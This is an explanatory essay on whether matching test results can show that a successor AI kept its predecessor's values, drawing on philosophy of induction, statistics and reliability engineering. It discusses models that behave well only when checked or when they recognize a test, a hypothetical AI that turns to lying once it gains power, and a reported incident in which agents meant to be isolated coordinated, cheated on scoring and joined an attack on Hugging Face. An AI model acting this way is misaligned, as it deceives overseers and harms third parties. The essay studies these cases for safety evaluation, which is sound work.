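# Whether comparing behavior can rule out changed values in an AI's successor

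## What is being compared, and what do matching results establish?

AI companies often replace one language model with another, usually because the new one is more capable. People who relied on the old model want the new one to keep the same priorities, refusing what the old one refused and asking permission where it asked. The common check is to give both models the same requests and compare what they do. If thousands of answers match, developers tend to infer that the priorities carried over.

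Inferring from matching results that a new model's values are unchanged means going from a finite number of observed answers to a claim about every situation the model might meet, including ones nobody thought of. Philosophers call this general difficulty the problem of induction. Engineers who certify flight software faced a quantitative version of it, and much of what statistics can contribute here comes from their work and from medicine.

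The question has become more practical because AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that Claude writes 80% of its own code and that human review of that code had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The figure is the company's own, and writing code is not the same as deciding what the next model should learn. Still, a person who cannot read most of what went into a successor has to rely more on its behavior to judge it.

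### Dispositions, values and drift

The predecessor is the system its developer already trusts, and the successor is the newer system that is to replace it. A behavioral comparison is any procedure that gives both systems inputs and judges them only by their outputs. Examples include benchmarks, trials with a small group of users, and attempts by a team of people to provoke bad answers. The judge can be a person or another AI model, but it must not consider either system's inner workings or how the system came to be.

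A disposition is how a system would act in each possible situation, including those that never occur. A glass can be fragile even if nothing ever hits it. Similarly, a model can be disposed to hand over a password under some pressure that no user ever applies.

A system's values are the dispositions that determine which outcomes or rules it favors when these conflict. A system can have values in this sense without feeling or wanting anything. Suppose a coding assistant could finish a job on time by using a password it found in a file, but its instructions forbid that. Finding the password takes ability, but the assistant's values determine whether it breaks the rule or finishes late. Most ordinary work involves no such conflict, so two systems with different values can give the same answers on most tasks.

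Value drift is an unintended difference in values between predecessor and successor. Many differences between the two are not drift. The successor may write shorter replies, or its developer may have deliberately made it stricter about medical advice. It may also refuse a request because it recognizes a danger that the predecessor missed, even though the predecessor would have refused too had it seen the danger. So a mismatch in behavior doesn't prove drift. Matching behavior also doesn't prove that the values are the same, because two systems can give the same answer for different reasons, and those reasons may lead to different answers in other cases.

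### An example with eight situations

In a small example, an assistant either complies with or refuses each request it receives. Three yes/no features of the situation matter: whether the request is risky, meaning that carrying it out could hurt someone; whether the user is authorized to make it; and whether a person will check the assistant's action before it takes effect. These give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations.

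The predecessor refuses risky requests from users without authorization and complies with everything else. In this example, the developers know that rule fully, though in practice they would know less. They run the successor on test requests. When a request is harmless, they let some actions go through unchecked and read the logs afterwards. When a request is risky, a tester always checks the action first. Their tests therefore never include a risky request that nobody checks.

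| Situation | Risky? | Authorized? | Checked? | Predecessor | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | complies | complies |
| 2 | no | yes | no | complies | complies |
| 3 | no | no | yes | complies | complies |
| 4 | no | no | no | complies | complies |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | complies | complies |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | refuses | refuses |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | complies | unknown |
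| 8 | yes | no | no | refuses | unknown |

The successor matches the predecessor in all six situations that the tests cover. It would do so if it had kept the predecessor's rule, but also if it refused unauthorized risky requests only when somebody is checking, in which case it would comply in situation 8. A system that had learned to recognize tests could show the same pattern, but so could one whose rule happens to have a gap in situations the tests don't cover.

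The six matches are also less informative than they look. In situations 1 to 4, the request is harmless and gives no reason to refuse, so almost any helpful assistant would comply. Helpfulness and caution conflict in four situations, but the tests include only two of them, situations 5 and 6.

### Rare situations and unanticipated ones

One reason a situation may be missing from a test set is that it is rare, meaning that the testers' procedure could produce it but seldom does. Suppose one test request in 50,000 combines an unusual language with an unusual topic, and the successor goes wrong on that combination. A tester who draws 3,000 requests has about a 6% chance of encountering it, while one who draws 150,000 has about a 95% chance. Testers can therefore overcome rarity by running more tests, though this adds expense.

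An unanticipated situation is one that no test contained and that the testers' method of producing tests would not have generated. Situations 7 and 8 are examples. However long the developers ran their procedure, they would not see a risky request go unchecked, because under that procedure a tester checks each one. Unanticipated situations can still be common once the system is in use. If customers switch off the checking step to save time, situations 7 and 8 might make up a good part of the traffic.

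Whether a situation counts as unanticipated depends on the test procedure, not on whether anyone has imagined it. An engineer's worry about situation 8 improves the comparison only if it changes how the team produces tests.

### What "ruling out" drift can mean

Someone who says a comparison has ruled out value drift may be making any of three claims, each of which needs a different kind of support.

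The most demanding sense is logical exclusion, which means that, given the observations and some stated assumptions, no system that has drifted could have produced these results. In the example, the six matches alone do not exclude drift, since the successor that complies in situation 8 also fits all six. If we also assume that the third feature never affects what the successor does, the matches do exclude drift, because the successor must then act the same way in situation 8 as in situation 6. The conclusion then depends on whether that assumption is true.

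A numerical bound is a claim about how often the two systems disagree, such as on no more than one request in a thousand, at 95% confidence. It allows infrequent drift, and it always refers to some population of requests.

A person has justified confidence that the successor will refuse in situation 8 when they have good grounds for expecting it to, even without a proof or a numerical estimate. People routinely rely on this kind of confidence, for example when they trust an experienced colleague with a task that neither of them has seen before.

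These claims cannot be ranked so that each implies the next. The successor's failure rate could be below one in a thousand even if it always fails in situation 8, provided that situation is uncommon. A developer might also have excellent reasons to expect a refusal in situation 8 without being able to estimate how often it would occur. An objection to one claim may therefore leave the others unaffected. For example, a skeptic who points out that behavior in situation 8 is logically open refutes the claim of logical exclusion but gives no reason to expect drift.

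### What 3,000 matches are worth

Sampling can put an upper bound on how often a successor and its predecessor disagree. Let p be the true rate of disagreement. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 matches and no mismatches, the bound is 0.1%.

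Doctors use the same calculation for complications that have not happened yet. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the exact form for small trials and warned against concluding that a treatment is harmless because limited data show no adverse events. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use the shortcut 3/n for samples of more than 30 patients.

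The 95% means that if the true rate of disagreement were above 0.1%, a run of 3,000 tests would show no disagreements less than one time in twenty. It is not a 95% probability that the successor is fine. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent draws from one population and that the judge scores each one correctly. Three thousand paraphrases of a single request therefore provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent tests. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean a thousand disagreements a day in a service that handles a million requests daily.

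Some statisticians think an analysis should not stop at such a bound. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss the Bayesian approach, where an analyst starts with a prior (a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data) and updates it. They show that when no events have been observed, different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. They recommend putting real background knowledge into the prior and reporting the whole result, and write, "It is better to be candid than conservative". By the same reasoning, even a statistical analysis of a successor AI's perfect test record can include other kinds of evidence, though this does not settle how much that evidence should count.

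### When the tolerable rate is very low

Some failures must be far rarer than one in a thousand, and engineers' experience with testing for such rare failures is discouraging. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a typical requirement for aircraft software, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours on average, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see a failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years. The paper also tries models that extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs. On data from six programs, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

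Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a program has run for t hours without failing and the assessor has no prior belief about it. The probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is then t/(t + s). When s equals t, this is one half, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for a thousand more. Prior belief can raise these odds, but an assessor who needs a median life of a million hours and can test for only a thousand must already believe, before the test begins, that the program has that median life.

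Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence could fill the gap, and part of their answer applies to AI succession. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds the next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five faithful successors in a row would therefore give 6/7, or about 86%, for the next. This assumes that the new product belongs to the same population as the old ones, and they knew of no convincing measure of similarity that could show this for software. They also considered whether small changes to a trusted design preserve its good properties. This often works in mechanical engineering, but in some large software systems reliability levels off after a long history of fixes, until the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

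The limits on testing aircraft may apply less to language models, because a developer can run millions of tests in parallel in a day instead of waiting for hours of flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that about 16 days of testing would be enough if a system received only one input a month and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second. They did not think real-time systems were ever like that, but a model that makes one grave decision a month might be. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, granted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but thought this left doubts about matters such as whether the test setup and the program that marks the answers can be trusted. They also rejected the common reading of their earlier paper as setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. An assessor always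 supports a claim with a particular degree of confidence, and the attainable combinations depend on the system and the evidence.

The 3/n rule uses only whether the behavior occurred in each test. To get more information from each test, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer to that prompt shows the unwanted behavior. Unlike the assistant in the eight-situation example, a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that has drawn a hundred refusals in a row may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing the unwanted behavior.

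They convert each prompt's elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and found that the highest score among n prompts rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n. So they fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extend it to a much larger one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low, which is the dangerous direction. The method also did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, although a model's choice between two options may not match what it does when it acts freely.

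This is progress on rare situations. A developer could adapt it to succession by estimating, for each prompt, the chance that predecessor and successor behave differently, though the experiments studied one model at a time. But the forecast depends on the explicit assumption that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state that they did not study shifts between the two, and they note that such shifts occur when attackers adapt to the model and when people use it in new settings. In the example, 900 prompts from situations 1 to 6 may well predict the worst of 90,000 prompts from the same situations, but that extrapolation does not extend to situation 8.

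### When part of deployment lies outside the tests

It is easy to work out what happens to the bound when that assumption fails. Let e be the share of deployment that falls outside the tested distribution. In the example, that is the share of requests that belong to situations 7 and 8. The overall rate of disagreement is then

(1 − e) × (rate inside the tested distribution) + e × (rate outside it).

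The tests limit the rate inside to about 3/n. They do not limit the rate outside at all, so the only safe figure for it is 1, meaning disagreement every time. The bound becomes

(1 − e)(3/n) + e.

With 3,000 matches and e at 1%, this gives 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.1%. With 30,000 matches it falls to 1.01%, and with three million to 1.0001%. It can't fall below 1%, because more testing shrinks only the first term. Once e is much larger than 3/n, further draws from the same distribution barely lower the total.

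For any safety argument that depends on an assumption, Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommended estimating the probability that the assumption holds and, for a conservative figure, counting every case in which it does not hold as a failure. They discussed this under the name "assumption coverage".

Estimating e is harder than using it. It can't be estimated from the tests, because by construction they contain no requests from outside the range they cover. A developer can use logs of earlier deployments to count how often requests fell outside what the tests of the time would have produced, but this assumes the next deployment will be similar to the last, and a more capable successor attracts new uses. The bound also gives every request equal weight, however much harm a wrong answer would do. If situation 8 makes up one request in 100,000 and a single wrong answer there does lasting damage,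 an excellent overall figure provides little reassurance.

A successor that behaves like its predecessor everywhere else would usually not disagree with it every time in a new situation, and there may be good grounds for assuming a disagreement rate much lower than 1 outside the tests. Those grounds have to come from somewhere other than the sample, however, and a recent incident gives some reason not to dismiss a rate of 1.

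In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large set of hacking exercises with AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps), and meant each agent to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR and the research group Redwood Research, reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of these agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and seem to have done so mainly to learn how the exercises' automated scorer worked.

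People had imagined AI agents conspiring before, but an exercise for one isolated agent does not include hundreds of other agents offering help, and more exercises of that kind would not have included them either. The situation arose because the isolation failed. It surprised one of the investigators, who had good professional reasons to expect trouble and titled a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

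Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active on the message board while the attack was gathering pace. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, although they recognized that it was out of scope and unethical. These agents were not a random sample, since many had mistakenly been given an impossible task and had gone looking for a way to cheat. Even so, anyone who had measured a rate of 0.1% on solitary agents and applied it to the message board would have been wrong by a factor of about 900. The incident is not evidence of value drift, because the investigators did not set out to compare a successor with a predecessor.

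## Why does agreement so far not settle what happens in a new kind of case?

A successor that has matched its predecessor 3,000 times may still differ from it in situation 8, the risky, unauthorized request that nobody checks. Most people would take the matches as some reason to expect a refusal there. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what could justify such an expectation, and one now argues that the puzzles they raised make reliable AI safety impossible.

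### The uniformity premise

The philosopher David Hume asked in 1739 what justifies expecting unobserved cases to be like observed ones. One of his examples was bread. *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reconstructs his argument roughly as follows.

1. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished the people who ate it. To conclude that the next such loaf will do so too, a person has to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The entry calls this assumption the uniformity principle.
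2. There are only two ways to argue for the principle: by reasoning alone, or from experience.
3. Reasoning alone can establish only what it would be contradictory to deny, and there is no contradiction in nature changing its course. As Hume wrote, "That the sun will not rise to-morrow is no less intelligible a proposition" than that it will.
4. Experience cannot establish the principle either. Someone who argues that nature has been uniform so far, and will therefore stay uniform, has already assumed that the future resembles the past.
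5. So there is no argument for the uniformity principle, and no chain of reasoning leads from the loaves already eaten to the next one.

The same reasoning applies to test requests. "The successor matched on 3,000 requests, so it will match on the next" holds only if the next request resembles the 3,000 in the relevant ways. A successor could, without contradiction, match 3,000 times and then stop. A developer might answer that earlier successors passed their tests and behaved well afterwards, but this appeal to experience relies on the assumption that the new successor resembles the old ones.

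The 3/n bound is pure mathematics, but applying it to the next request assumes that the request comes from the same population as the tests. That is a factual assumption, and a narrower form of the uniformity principle. The narrower form is an improvement because developers can partly check it against logs of real use.

Hume thought that habit produces such inferences, as a kind of natural instinct, and that it may go wrong less often than reasoning would. He did not advise anyone to stop making them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Don Garrett and David Owen read him as describing how the mind works, not as denying that its expectations are justified. Concluding that an inference is unjustified because no chain of reasoning supports it requires assuming that only a chain of reasoning can justify an inference. Many replies to Hume reject that assumption.

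This disputed premise determines whether the argument shows only that a developer cannot logically rule out changed values, or also that the developer cannot justifiably be confident the values are unchanged. If it shows both, we are equally unjustified in being confident that the next loaf of bread will nourish us.

### Two regularities that fit the same record

Even if a developer assumes that nature is uniform, agreement so far doesn't settle what happens in a new kind of case. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in the mid-twentieth century with an invented color word, "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before some future date t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. If the green regularity continues, emeralds first examined after t will be green, but if the grue regularity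 continues, they will be blue. The record fits both regularities equally well, and the assumption that nature is uniform doesn't tell us which will continue.

Goodman argued that "grue" isn't artificial just because its definition mentions a date. Suppose "bleen" is defined like "grue" but with the colors swapped. Someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date. Goodman proposed that people should instead rely on the terms they have often used in past predictions, which he called entrenched.

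Two hypotheses could explain why a successor AI has agreed with its predecessor so far. One is that it always agrees. The other is that it agrees only until some condition C holds. C could be a date, a lack of supervision, access to a large sum of money, or the presence of other agents offering help. If C held in none of the tests, every match fits both hypotheses.

In the eight-situation example, the six matches fit four rules equally well, since the successor may comply or refuse in each of situations 7 and 8. It may keep the predecessor's rule. It may comply in both, dropping its caution when nobody is checking. It may refuse in both, which makes it stricter than the predecessor. Or it may follow a rule that looks perverse, refusing the authorized user and complying with the unauthorized one.

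A developer who suspects a particular C can often rule out that rival by producing C in a test, but many other rivals remain. With 20 yes/no features instead of three, there are 1,048,576 situations, and a team that tested a million of them would leave 48,576 in which the successor could behave either way. When C is a future date, the developer can't test the successor under C before that date arrives.

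There is no known reason why a stone's color should depend on when someone looked at it, so nobody worries that emeralds are grue. Conditional good behavior is much more familiar. For example, drivers slow down for speed cameras and speed up again afterwards. A system whose training rewarded refusals only in cases that were checked might acquire a rule with a similar condition. "Behaves while watched" is about as entrenched, in Goodman's sense, as "behaves", so we can't dismiss the rival hypothesis here the way we dismiss grue. Some people would still prefer the hypothesis of plain agreement because it is simpler, but whether simplicity is a good guide to what a network has learned depends on facts about networks.

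### Plus, quus and dispositions

Saul Kripke raised a related puzzle in a 1982 book on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus", which *Meaning and Rule-Following* quotes Kripke as defining in this way:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

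All your past sums fit quus as well as plus. So perhaps, to stay true to what you meant, you should have answered 5.

This resembles the grue problem, but Kripke's skeptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus, not what you will answer next time. *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Kripke draws from Wittgenstein the conclusion that no fact about a speaker's behavior, mind or social life determines what she means by her words.

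A natural reply is that your dispositions determine what you meant. On this view, you meant plus because you would have answered 125 if anybody had asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes this as one of the two most discussed direct answers to the skeptic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three problems for it.

Dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before finishing reading them, so nobody is disposed to give any sum for them. A quus-like function that differs from addition only for those numbers therefore fits all of a person's dispositions.

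People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. If dispositions determined which rule a person was following, a habitual mistake would be a correct answer under a slightly different rule.

Finally, meaning seems to involve what someone ought to do, while a disposition covers only what they would do. A tired person who means plus ought to answer 125 even if she is about to say 115. Guardo tries to state this objection in full in *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning*, because he thinks neither Kripke nor his followers had done so.

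The objection about what one ought to do does not matter for predicting behavior. A developer who asks whether the successor will refuse in situation 8 wants to know what it will do, and needs no theory of what the word "risky" means to it. Since values here are a kind of disposition, there is a fact about what the successor would do in situation 8, but the tests have not revealed it. This differs from the problem raised by Kripke's skeptic, who denies that there is any fact to find.

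The finiteness objection takes a different form for a language model. A model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length and reads them as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fix how likely each reply is to each prompt. A model's dispositions, unlike a person's, therefore cover every prompt it can take. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different 1,000-token prompts has about 4,700 digits, so no one will ever run more than a tiny fraction of them.

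Saying that a model has a disposition therefore does not help a tester much. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) consider the suggestion that training gives a language model a disposition that extends to new cases. They respond with a version of Kripke's question, asking how anyone knows that it is a plus disposition and not a quus disposition.

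A forecast of the successor's behavior also has to allow for errors. If the successor complies in situation 8 because it fails to notice the danger, that error does the same damage as value drift would.

### Addition beyond the trained length

Barman and colleagues turned the plus/quus puzzle into an experiment. They gave each of six language models further training on 50,000 addition problems. The maximum length of the numbers was six digits for the three smallest models and up to 30 digits for the largest. They then tested each model on 2,000 new problems in each of three ranges: within the trained length, one or two digits longer, and three or four digits longer. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The results are averages over three runs.

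| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | Correct 1–2 digits beyond | Correct 3–4 digits beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

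GPT-2 small and OPT-125M had not learned addition well even within the trained length, so their scores of zero show little. The other four models are more informative, especially Lucie-7B, which was nearly perfect up to 30 digits and nearly always wrong at 33 or 34.

The researchers then tried giving the models extra structure. One method, auxiliary supervision, adds numerical information to the model's input and trains its internal states to represent features such as magnitude and carrying. Another, the Abacus method, labels each digit with its column. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with each method, again on numbers of up to 20 digits. The auxiliary version got 98.5% right within the trained length, 73.4% at one or two digits beyond it, and 10.4% at three or four. The Abacus version got 91.8%, 72.9% and 34.2% on the same ranges.

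The auxiliary version looked better on results up to two digits beyond the trained length, but a little further out, the Abacus version was more than three times as accurate. Good results near the tested range therefore didn't even show which system would do better farther away. Barman and colleagues attribute the Abacus result to an inductive bias, meaning a built-in tendency to extend the training examples in one way rather than another. The column information constrains what the network learns from the same kind of examples, though it contains no instructions for carrying.

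Two further experiments bear on comparing systems by their outputs. In one, researchers gave models a written procedure for adding digit by digit and asked them to show every step as they followed it. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those. Its accuracy fell to 39% on 35-digit sums. In the other experiment, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 91.6% and 90.2% of a set of 214 school word problems. When the researchers asked each model to write a general formula for a similar problem and apply it to the new numbers, the scores fell to 86.9% and 72.0%, widening the gap between the models from 1.4 points to about 15.

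Barman and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they present the collapse on longer sums as what the plus/quus problem predicts. Kripke's skeptic makes no prediction about performance, and his argument would apply just as well to a model that added correctly at every length anyone ever tried. The experiments provide ordinary empirical evidence that these networks, trained in this way, do not add correctly when sums are much longer than those they trained on. The models were also small by current standards. The researchers acknowledge that longer sums test both whether a network can represent the longer numbers and whether it can add them, and that they did not fully separate the two. They also say that tools or stronger built-in structure might extend the range.

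The experiments show much less about values. A model that gets a 33-digit sum wrong has failed at the task, not put another outcome ahead of it. A difference in values would appear where outcomes or rules conflict, and addition involves no such conflict. The experiments also compared each model's answers with the correct ones, rather than comparing a successor with its predecessor. The researchers chose in advance to vary the length of the sums, so longer sums were not an unanticipated situation.

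The addition example still shows that near-perfect performance across a whole range of cases can coexist with near-total failure just outside it. Whether refusing dangerous requests follows the same pattern is an open empirical question. Refusing takes no long calculation, so there may be no similarly sudden drop in performance. But in unfamiliar cases, a tester can still calculate the correct sum, while no such formula exists for deciding whether a refusal is right.

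### Infinitely many misaligned functions

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, draws a far more sweeping conclusion from puzzles of this kind. He calls alignment, the effort to make AI behavior conform to human values, a fool's errand. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), an opinion article for Scientific American, summarizes a paper he published in the journal AI & Society.

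He argues that people can put a language model into an endless variety of situations, so the number of functions it might have learned (rules that map situations to behavior) is effectively infinite. Researchers can observe the model in only a tiny fraction of those situations. No safety test has shown how a model acts when it really has power over humanity, because no model has had such power.

Arvan then compares two functions. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie from then on. Both fit all the data up to that date. He concludes that no research, including research on models' internal workings, could reveal which function a model had learned until it was too late. He instead recommends the methods societies use with people, such as police, military and social practices that reward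 good behavior and deter bad behavior.

The date in his example has passed, and no AI has gained power over humanity. This does not weaken the argument, since he could choose a later date.

Arvan is right that both functions fit the data. The question is whether it follows that no evidence can favor the aligned one, and a little probability theory helps here. For any two hypotheses A and B,

odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true).

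If A and B predict the test results equally well, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

Suppose a developer starts out 50% confident that the successor agrees with its predecessor everywhere, 10% confident that it agrees until condition C, and 40% confident that it differs in ways the tests would reveal. The successor passes every test, which eliminates the third possibility. The developer should now be 50/60, or about 83%, confident of full agreement and 10/60, or about 17%, confident of agreement until C. The odds between these two are still five to one, and even a million more matches before C would not change them.

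So Arvan is right that matching results can't favor "agrees" over "agrees until C". The tests still raised confidence in full agreement from 50% to 83% by ruling out other possibilities. Non-sampling evidence, meaning grounds for a prediction other than observed outputs on test inputs, could change the five-to-one odds. Suppose the developer learns something about the successor's training that is three times as likely if the successor agrees everywhere as if it departs under C. The odds become fifteen to one, and confidence in full agreement rises to about 94%.

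Arvan could reply that facts about training are finite observations too, and that someone can always describe a misaligned function that fits them as well. That is true, so no such evidence will exclude every rival, but it can still favor one hypothesis over the others. Someone can adjust a rival to fit each new finding, but being able to describe the adjusted rival doesn't establish how probable it was to begin with.

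The infinitely many misaligned functions greatly outnumber the aligned ones, but this does not show that misalignment is overwhelmingly likely. That inference requires every function to be equally probable, which is impossible for an infinite list because any equal share above zero would add up to more than 100%. A person can consistently give full agreement a probability of 90% and the infinitely many rivals 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, which add up to 10%. Another can just as consistently give full agreement 10%. In the eight-situation example, three of the four remaining rules differ from the predecessor's, but the chance of a difference is 75% only for someone who has a reason, beyond the count itself, to treat the four as equally probable.

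### Bridges, medicines and people

If underdetermination alone made it unreasonable to trust an AI system, it would also make it unreasonable to trust almost anything else, including bridges, medicines and people. A bridge's 50-year record of carrying traffic fits both "carries traffic" and "carries traffic until the first of next month". A medicine that has helped every patient so far might stop helping, and an honest colleague's record also fits "honest until C". An argument that would rule out trust so broadly is probably mistaken somewhere.

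This reply also applies to Arvan's own remedy. We think police and social pressure keep people in line because they mostly have so far, which is an induction from observed cases. For a powerful AI system, the rival hypothesis that deterrence works only until the system is strong enough to ignore the police is not even far-fetched.

Still, the reply shows only that underdetermination by itself is no reason for distrust, not that trust in a successor is as well founded as trust in a bridge. Engineers rely on their knowledge of how steel carries loads and weakens with age, as well as on the number of past crossings. A bridge also can't detect an inspection, so it has no way to perform differently during one. Arvan says that language models can tell when someone is testing them. If a successor can too, that ability is a possible mechanism for behaving well only under test.

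Stove (1965), in *Hume, probability, and induction*, offered a related reply to Hume's argument about induction. He argued that Hume used "demonstrative" and "probable" to sort arguments by the kind of premise they use, not by how strongly their premises support their conclusions. On this reading, Hume never considered, and so never refuted, the view that experience can make a conclusion probable without proving it. Historically, most readers have taken Hume to be a more thorough skeptic than that. Whichever reading is correct, failing to prove a conclusion is different from failing to support it, so tests that cannot exclude drift may still give some reason to expect agreement. The distinction does not settle how much support a given set of matches provides, or where that support comes from.

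### Local facts in place of a universal principle

In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) argued that there are no universal rules of induction, an answer that suits engineering better than a general defense of induction would. In his view, some fact about the particular subject must always justify an inference from observed to unobserved cases. A chemist who melts a few samples of bismuth at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth melts at 271°C, because samples of one element generally share such properties. Someone who melts a few pieces of wax can't use an inference of the same form to conclude that all wax melts at the same temperature, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

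If this is right, a developer needs a fact about this successor that connects the tested situations with the untested ones, and doesn't need to show that nature is uniform. The developer can investigate that fact. Norton counts it as a strength of his theory that people can assess and control the risk in an induction by investigating the facts behind it. In the eight-situation example, the assumption that checking makes no difference to the successor would provide this connection if it is true. If it is false, observing more refusals in situation 6 would not help.

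*For Universal Rules, Against Induction* (2022) objects that local inductions must rely on general principles, and that the need to justify those principles brings back Hume's problem of induction. For instance, the claim that samples of an element share a melting point is a generalization from a limited number of samples. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to answer Hume, but less so for a developer, who would be in a very good position if the facts behind a judgment about a successor were as well established as those of chemistry.

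The other objection comes from Thomas Kelly, as described in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* Kelly thinks the natural place to challenge Norton is where people seem to reason well from a sample without knowing any relevant local facts. If there are such cases, a long run of matches might deserve some weight even for a system that nobody understands. The same paper defends Norton's theory against a criticism of this type by the philosopher Richard Dawid. The dispute matters in practice for an unfamiliar successor because, on Norton's view, matches with no known fact behind them don't justify conclusions about untested cases.

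The main reply to anyone who uses Norton's theory to dismiss the worry about drift is that the necessary local facts may not hold for a new AI system, or may hold without anyone having established them. Littlewood and Strigini met the same obstacle in conventional software when they found no convincing measure of how similar a new product is to its predecessors. An AI successor may differ from its predecessor in architecture, training data and training method simultaneously, so a fact that researchers established for the old system may not hold for the new one.

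It is also easy to assume, without noticing, that a fact about one subject holds for another. A teacher who sees a pupil add six-digit numbers correctly 95% of the time can reasonably expect the pupil to get most nine-digit sums right too, because a child who can carry from one column to the next can usually keep going. SmolLM-135M was nearly as accurate on numbers of up to six digits but got none of the nine- and ten-digit sums right, so what is true of pupils was not true of this network. Similarly, someone who watches a successor refuse dangerous requests and give good reasons may expect it to refuse when nobody is checking, as a conscientious person would. That expectation also relies on a fact about people, and the refusals do not show whether anything similar is true of the successor.

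## Do the no-free-lunch theorems make test results worthless for untested cases?

A developer with no established facts about how a successor generalizes might treat every possible pattern of behavior as equally likely. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer showed that, under this assumption, no method of learning from examples does better on average than a coin toss on cases outside the examples. This result and related ones are called the "no-free-lunch theorems". Sterkenburg and Grünwald report in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021) that some philosophers have read them as a more radical version of Hume's skepticism.

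If that reading were right, 3,000 matches between predecessor and successor would be worthless as evidence not only about situation 8 but also about the 3,001st ordinary request.

### What Wolpert and Schaffer proved

In these theorems, a learning algorithm is any rule that takes some labeled examples and returns a prediction for every case. In the simplest version each label is yes or no. A labeling gives the correct label for every possible case, and the algorithm sees only part of it. The theorem is then:

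Any learning algorithm, given any sample that leaves some cases out, has an error rate of exactly 1/2 on those cases when averaged with equal weight over all possible labelings.

The proof pairs labelings that differ only on one left-out case. The algorithm receives the same examples from both members of a pair, so it makes the same prediction for both, which is right for one and wrong for the other. This is true for every pair and every left-out case, so accuracy on left-out cases averages 1/2 over all labelings, whatever the algorithm does.

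Sterkenburg and Grünwald also give a version closer to the original theorems, in which chance partly determines each case's label, and the answer is still 1/2. They add that the result assumes each prediction is scored as right or wrong, and may not hold for other measures of error.

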